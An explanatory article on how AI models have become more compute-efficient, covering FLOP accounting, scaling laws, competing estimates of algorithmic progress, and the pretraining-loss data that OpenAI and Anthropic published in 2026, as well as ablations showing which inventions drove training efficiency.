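# The trend toward smaller and more efficient AI models, compared with earlier technologies

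## What efficiency means for an AI model and how it is measured

One AI model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computation, fewer parameters, less energy or less money. By that standard, AI has improved quickly for more than a decade. Small models now handle tasks that once needed the largest ones, often at a small fraction of the earlier price. Meanwhile, developers have kept spending more on their biggest models. Steam engines, lamps, computer chips, solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencing also became far more efficient, and comparing AI with them is one way to judge how unusual its trend is and how long it might last.

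### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. A 70-billion-parameter model consists of a file of 70 billion numbers and a fairly short program that applies them.

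Language models process text in chunks called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so 75 words come to about 100 tokens. Different models can split the same text differently.

Training sets the model's parameters. Developers run text through the network, compare its prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. For a leading model, the first and largest stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The parameters stay fixed,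 and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A developer pays for a training run once but for inference every time the model answers a question.

### Counting the operations

Researchers measure both kinds of work in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind that computer chips perform. Two rules of thumb, which go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the approximate count:

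- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in when a token passes through the network. Training follows this forward pass with a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so it adds 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6.

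In 2022, for example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need more than 18 years to do this. Inference takes 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token, so a 750-word answer (about 1,000 tokens) takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about a seventh of a second on the same machine. After roughly 4.2 billion such answers, inference has used as much computation as training did. For a model of any size, this happens when it has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, because training takes three times as many operations per token.

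These are good approximations for ordinary models. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the training rule with a full count for three models in Meta's Llama 2 family and found the full count 12 to 20 percent higher.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" designs, a small routing component picks a few of the network's many sub-networks to process each token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and only these count in the formulas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. With 33 trillion training tokens, its pretraining takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and its inference takes 98 billion operations per token. Later training stages must be counted separately. For reinforcement learning,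 in which a model writes answers and developers reward the good ones, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations for both writing the answers and learning from them.

The other complication is long text. To process a token, a language model also compares it with earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues left this computation out because their texts were short, at about 1,000 tokens. By their formula, in a model as wide as the largest Llama 2 (8,192 numbers for each token), ordinary attention over a million tokens would take about ten times as much computation as everything else, so the second rule of thumb would give a figure that is far too low.

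### Operations, size, energy and price

A more efficient AI model may perform fewer operations, be smaller, use less energy or cost less to use. People often talk about these four quantities as if they were one.

A model's size determines how much memory it needs, and so which machines can hold it, while the number of operations determines how much work those machines do. In a simple model that uses all its parameters for every token, a larger size means more operations per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only some of its parameters for each token, so although it is about 23 times the size of Chinchilla, by the rule of thumb it needs 30 percent fewer operations per token. The design of the attention mechanism also affects the number of operations. After DeepSeek redesigned it, V4-Pro needs only 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, at a length of a million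 tokens, even though it has more active parameters.

Energy use depends on the operations a model performs and on how well the operator runs the machines. A chip that handles many users' requests together, in a batch, uses less energy per request than one that handles them one at a time. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant, after a 33-fold fall in one year. The median prompt is not a fixed task, so the fall does not measure efficiency alone. The figure covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines kept ready for surges, and overheads such as cooling. A narrower method, mostly limited to the active AI chips, gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. Two published measurements of one Llama model, made with different methods,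 differed sixfold. Energy figures from different sources are therefore hard to compare unless they cover the same equipment.

Price is the measure least directly tied to computation, because it also reflects what chips cost and how hard sellers compete. Most sellers quote a price per million tokens, but users care about the price of a finished task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can use a great many tokens that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills these as output. A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive to use. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) tracks the cost of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.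 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold but the cost fell only about threefold, which means that each token had become nearly three times as expensive.

### Loss, benchmark scores and scaling laws

Comparing the efficiency of models requires a measure of how well they perform. The most basic measure is loss. For each token in a text the model has not seen, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token based on the ones before it. Loss is the average of these values. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

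Loss falls in a regular pattern as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when training data is plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. By the same formula, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla, fitted a fuller version in 2022 after training more than 400 models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, gives it as

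L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that come from the fit. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training data grows.

A developer can reach the same loss with a large model and less text or with a smaller model and more text. If the only aim is the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, the best mix is about 20 tokens per parameter, with model size and data growing in equal proportion. Earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.4 times larger, compared with about 3.2 times under the newer rule. Well-known models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, were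 trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and were too large for the amount of text used.

The 20-to-1 rule accounts only for training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds expected inference to the calculation and shows that a developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model on more tokens. This takes more operations in training but fewer for each answer. Which of two models is more efficient may therefore depend on how many people will use them.

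A better design or better data lowers the loss a model can reach with a given amount of compute. This improves algorithmic efficiency, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines as the compute needed to reach a certain performance threshold. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 and which scores higher on a range of tests.

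Those tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, and most comparisons between companies' models rely on them. Loss is hard to compare between models because it depends on how each one splits text into tokens. But a model's training data may have included some of the benchmark questions, which inflates its score. Epoch AI adds that distilled models, small ones trained on the outputs of larger ones, tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Both problems could make efficiency seem to improve faster than it does.

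### Fixed performance and the frontier

Suppose three models take the same test. Model A scores 60 and costs $10 to run, model B scores 70 for $40, and model C scores 65 for $50. Someone who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose C, since B is both better and cheaper. A and B lie on the cost-performance frontier, the line that joins the cheapest models that reach each score. The model with the highest score, at the far end of the line, is what people usually mean by a "frontier model".

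Progress moves this line in two ways. Old scores become cheaper, and the far end extends to higher scores, usually at a higher cost than before. An invented example shows how both can happen together. Let efficiency improve fourfold each year, so that a given score costs a quarter of what it did a year earlier, and let the leading company triple its training budget each year. The table gives the cost of training a model that reaches each score:

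| Score | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $12 million | $3 million | $0.75 million |
| 72 | no such model | $36 million | $9 million |
| 82 | no such model | no such model | $108 million |

The cost of reaching a score of 60 falls 16-fold in two years, while the cost of the best model rises ninefold, from $12 million to $108 million. Efficiency is still improving even though the best model costs more. With nine times the money and 16 times the efficiency, the leading company in effect has 144 times its original budget.

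*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such a gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. In the example, a company that never raised its budget above $12 million could after two years train a model that scores above 72. The leader gets the same improvement on a larger budget, so it stays ahead while everyone else reaches its earlier level. The exception is a task with a ceiling on performance, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s and more spending brings almost no improvement.

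The same split appears in the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year while the cost of running the frontier models through the same tests was rising 3- to 18-fold. The estimated fall counts only models on the cost-performance frontier, and including the rest makes the yearly fall little more than half as large.

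### Converting rates

Some researchers report how long a quantity takes to halve, while others report the factor by which it falls each year. A quantity that halves every h months falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) in a year, so halving every 8 months means a yearly fall of 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. The 13-fold yearly fall in price that Genewein and colleagues cite is therefore a halving about every 3.2 months (12/3.7).

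| Halving time | Fall in one year | The same in percent | Fall in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 29% | 6-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 50% | 32-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 65% | 180-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 75% | 1,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 90% | 100,000-fold |
| 3.2 months | 13-fold | 92% | 370,000-fold |

Annual percentages make rapid declines in cost look more alike than they are. If two costs start out equal and one falls 90 percent a year while the other falls 92 percent, the first will be about three times the second after five years.

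Figures that cover periods other than a year also need converting to annual rates. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A 200-fold fall in four years is about 3.8-fold a year, or a halving roughly every six months. Epoch AI's threefold fall in eight months would be 5.2-fold over a full year if the pace held, but two data points are weak evidence that it would.

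Yearly improvements from separate causes multiply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year and algorithms about 3-fold, which together cut the cost of the same work by a factor of 4.5 each year. These rates all measure progress over time. Studies of solar panels and batteries often use a learning curve instead, which measures progress against the total number of units produced.

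## Computing power needed to train a model to a given ability

The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has fallen rapidly since at least 2012, but estimates of the rate range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. The lowest estimate comes from image recognition, where researchers can measure the fall most directly.

### A fixed target in image recognition

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and set off the modern boom in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used its accuracy as a fixed target. A network met the target if the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. They trained later designs and measured how much computation each needed to reach that target. EfficientNet-B0,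 which Google researchers published in 2019, reached it with 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months over seven years.

Few measurements of this kind are better controlled. The photographs, labels and pass mark stayed the same throughout. Hernandez and Brown could run the networks and count the operations, whereas studies of commercial language models often have to rely on estimates. An ordinary image classifier also does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each photograph, so it cannot make up for weak training by working longer on its answer. However, the method tracks only one fairly easy target, AlexNet's score, and the computing power needed to reach harder targets may not have fallen at the same rate.

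In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a scaling law to published results for many ImageNet classifiers. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, compared with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold, so it includes the 16-month estimate. They also concluded that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as more compute had.

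### Predicting text

For language models, the nearest equivalent of AlexNet's accuracy is a given loss on a given text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. They started from a scaling law with one term for model size and one for training data, and let better methods stretch both quantities as the years passed. In simplified form:

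L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. A model with N parameters from a later year performs like a larger model from an earlier one. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95 percent interval, 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The researchers still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to growth in compute, because developers had increased the compute used in training runs faster than their methods improved.

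It is hard to separate the two causes with a regression of this kind because developers tend to adopt new methods and increase their budgets at the same time. If every later model is both better designed and larger, fast algorithmic progress with weak returns to compute fits the data almost as well as slow algorithmic progress with strong returns.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem, and they also replaced loss with measured ability. A single benchmark is no use for a long comparison, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale:

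score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

The next step links capability to training compute F:

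C = k·ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To isolate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

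The weakest part of the estimate is k, which rests on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply improvements of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. With statistical error added, the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

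Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability fell, using public estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how reliable Scher judged each score to be was about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year.

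The estimated yearly reduction in training compute varies widely by score, from 2-fold at an index score of 50 to 30,000-fold at 45. The first model recorded at 45 was Grok 3, a very large model from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute, by outside estimates. The 30,000-fold rate reflects the short gap between these releases rather than a vastly better training method.

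A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. The critic said their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looked like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average dropped to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also complained more broadly that the estimate depends too much on choices that should not matter, and this seems right. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix, got results between 2- and 400-fold with a median of about 10-fold, and judged it unreliable. Scher forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

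The largest dataset belongs to Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They modelled the odds of success on it, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

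ln(odds) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Using ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The period term represents progress shared by all developers, the developer term represents a company's lasting advantage, and the last term represents whatever remains for the individual model.

Between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025), shared progress improved models as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.4-fold a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was 11-fold over the same interval, or about 4.4-fold a year.

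Companies differed far more than that. By this estimate, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written, so some of its advantage reflects computation done elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute a major developer's model needed to score at least 15 percent, after a correction for guessing. That amount fell 50-fold in roughly two years, or close to 8,000-fold with small developers included.

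The table converts all of these results to yearly rates.

| Study | Performance held fixed | Fall in training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
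| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score, 2022–2025 | 3.4-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | combined benchmark scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest model | low MMLU-Pro score | about 7-fold | about 90 with small developers |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best methods | combined benchmark scale | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Scher | benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 for single scores |

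### Typical models and record holders

Except for the AlexNet estimate, the low estimates come from regressions over many models, both typical and outstanding, and are mostly close to 3-fold a year, while the high estimates come from tracking the most efficient models.

These two rates can differ a great deal because models vary so much in efficiency. After adjusting for release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With such variation, the record for the least compute will keep falling as developers release more models, even if typical methods don't improve. Errors in the compute estimates also lower the record, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to set a new one, while an overestimated model usually doesn't affect it.

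Both rates are valid, but for different questions. The rate based on record holders is better for estimating how soon a small company could match last year's best model. The slower rate is probably closer to what a leading company gains from better methods when it trains its next model, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from and cannot pick its method after seeing which of hundreds worked best.

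The measured rate also depends on the score chosen. Small models can reach a low score, and they are cheap to experiment with and can learn from larger models. At high scores, there may be only two or three record holders over a few months, so a trend line through them is weak evidence. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale of compute because they did not have enough data to test this. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, no single yearly rate applies to every scale.

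The pace of progress changed after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of the combined benchmark scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A study whose data end in 2023 does not cover this change.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

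Reasoning models also expose the biggest difference between the studies, which is whether they count only pretraining or the later stages as well. Until late 2026, outsiders could not see how far the two had drifted apart in the leading companies' models. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's. (This is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 work on scaling laws.)

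OpenAI measures log-perplexity, another name for loss, on text from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Anthropic's numbers are on a different scale, so losses can only be compared within one company. The table gives some of the figures from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

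| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scores 10.5 points above the first. OpenAI's o3 beats GPT-4o by 22 points with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that loss measures.

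On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. By a rough estimate, with k at 0.168, closing that gap by pretraining alone would have taken about 80 times as much compute (e^(0.74/0.168)). The same calculation gives about 11 times for the three Sonnets. A study based on loss would show almost no progress in either case.

The 80-fold figure is not purely a saving, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and a model that reasons at length uses more for every answer. Published estimates of training compute often cover only pretraining, so benchmark studies such as Scher's include the higher scores of reasoning models but leave out both kinds of extra compute. Comparing benchmark scores with pretraining compute therefore overstates the saving, although loss understates progress in ability.

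A given drop in pretraining loss has not always brought the same gain in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models improved enormously during the slower period, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes almost all of that improvement to training after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. When the loss began falling faster in 2026, capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's account of METR's findings.

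OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve's figures allow for this. The test set is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in 2026 is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible. Because the curve plots loss against time rather than compute, it cannot by itself show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

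### Compute or algorithms at the frontier

Researchers disagree sharply about how much of the improvement in AI models comes from compute and how much from algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models. Their regression credits compute with 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They estimate that more compute could explain the entire improvement between the two. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

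Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much compute grew. The gains from more compute and better methods multiply, so their logarithms add, and each one's share of the total growth is its share of that sum. Mertens and colleagues found that, between their first and last periods, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold and shared progress contributed a 7.5-fold gain. The natural logarithms are 8.5 and 2.0, which gives compute a share of 81 percent. This calculation is cruder than theirs but gives a similar result. If compute had grown only 50-fold, its share would be 66 percent, and with tenfold growth it would be 53 percent. If a company's largest training run stayed the same size, all of its progress would come from something other than scale.

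The 5,000-fold figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Growth of 5,000-fold from there would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 40 times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. If GPT-4.5 instead took 10²⁶ operations, compute grew about 120-fold and its share by the same arithmetic falls to 70 percent, which would still make it the larger factor over those years, but by a much smaller margin.

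GPT-4.5 is also an odd choice to represent the frontier of early 2025. It was exceptionally large but lacked the new reasoning training, and o1, which OpenAI had released in full two months earlier, already scored higher on both broad capability scales (142.5 against 137 on Anthropic's, and 2.28 against 2.09 on Ho and colleagues'). No reliable public compute estimates exist for o1, and a dataset that requires them will tend to leave out reasoning models, which benefited most from new methods. With o1 as the end point, the regression's estimate of compute's share would probably have been smaller.

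The two sides also cover different years. The data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, before the steep fall in loss that both OpenAI and Anthropic report for 2026. Their result is therefore good evidence that scale drove much of the progress from 2022 to early 2025, but weak evidence about the models of 2026. Ho and colleagues, with data up to late 2025, reach an intermediate estimate. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and about 0.3 units of that would have happened with no increase in compute, so the algorithmic share is a little over half. Their uncertainty range, 0.1 to 0.5 units, is wide enough to allow almost any share. An informal essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives a guess of 60 or 80 percent.

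Kaplan, unlike outside researchers, knows how much computing power Anthropic's training runs used. But Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for safety duties, and Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. Evidence that strong models need less than 10²⁶ supports that request. His statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest may be exceptions.

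### When the compute estimates are too high

Nearly all of these studies depend on outside estimates for at least some closed models, and earlier evidence suggested that the estimates were too high. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. After Kaplan's article, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, revised his figures in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now considers a figure about a quarter as large. He still expects that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

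An error of this size affects some studies more than others. It does not affect the image-recognition results, because Hernandez and Brown ran the networks themselves. The 2024 work on loss is also mostly unaffected, because it draws largely on models described in published papers.

For the 2025 scale, the returns to compute, k, come from Llama models whose size and training data Meta made public, so errors in estimates of closed models' compute do not affect k. Only the yearly change in b matters, so overestimating every closed model's compute by the same factor would cancel out, but a growing error would not. If the factor by which outsiders overestimated frontier compute doubled each year, the true efficiency gain would be 12-fold a year instead of 6-fold. Sellers have become more secretive about their models since GPT-4, so a growing error of this kind is quite plausible, and it would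 mean that methods have improved faster than Ho and colleagues estimated.

Errors in estimating training compute can bias Scher's analysis in either direction. Overestimating the compute used by the first model to reach a score exaggerates the later fall, while overestimating a later model's compute can hide a real fall by keeping that model from counting as a record holder.

In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the term for each developer absorbs any constant error in that company's compute estimates, so the error doesn't affect the estimate of shared progress. The comparison at the frontier is much more sensitive to errors because it rests on single models. Correcting a tenfold overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would move 0.79 of log-odds from the compute term to the other terms, if the rest of the regression stayed the same. That is about a quarter of what a 5,000-fold increase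 in compute contributes.

Compute still matters to the companies at the frontier, even though training a model to a given ability takes less of it. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that money pays for serving customers, and part pays for experiments that lead to better methods. Some of what these studies count as algorithmic progress therefore comes from compute used for research rather than for the final training run.

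## Which inventions made training more efficient

Two changes account for most of the known gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a correction to the balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute at larger scales, while most other improvements have each saved less than half the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt old and new training methods and compared them directly to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for these years.

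### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation experiment measures what one component contributes by removing it or replacing it with an older version. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Saving in compute |
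|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | after each block | before each block | 1.87-fold |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, applied between multiplications | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
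| Normalization formula | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | several | several | under 1.05-fold |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the individual figures predicts that a transformer with the old normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule would need 3.55 times as much compute. When the researchers trained one, it needed only 1.33 times as much based on their fitted trends, or 2.7 times based on individual training runs. They suggest that the parts of each design suit one another. An old engine may run worse in a modern car than in its original one, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each new one helps.

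### Why the transformer's advantage grows with scale

Before 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

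L = 1.9 + A/C^α

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the unavoidable part of the loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The effect of this small difference grows with compute. Ten times more compute removes 19 percent of the transformer's avoidable loss (the part above 1.9) but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The LSTM needs about 24 times more compute, or 10^(0.093/0.067), to remove 19 percent. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

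A gain of this kind is scale-dependent, meaning the factor it saves depends on how much compute the developer uses. The smaller improvements in the table showed little sign of scale dependence. Reversing four of them at once changed the transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so they save about the same factor in small and large runs.

Switching from LSTMs to transformers improves training efficiency more at larger scales. For models as large as the leading ones, the improvement is about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundred-fold at the scale of 2023, without any further invention. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware over ten years.

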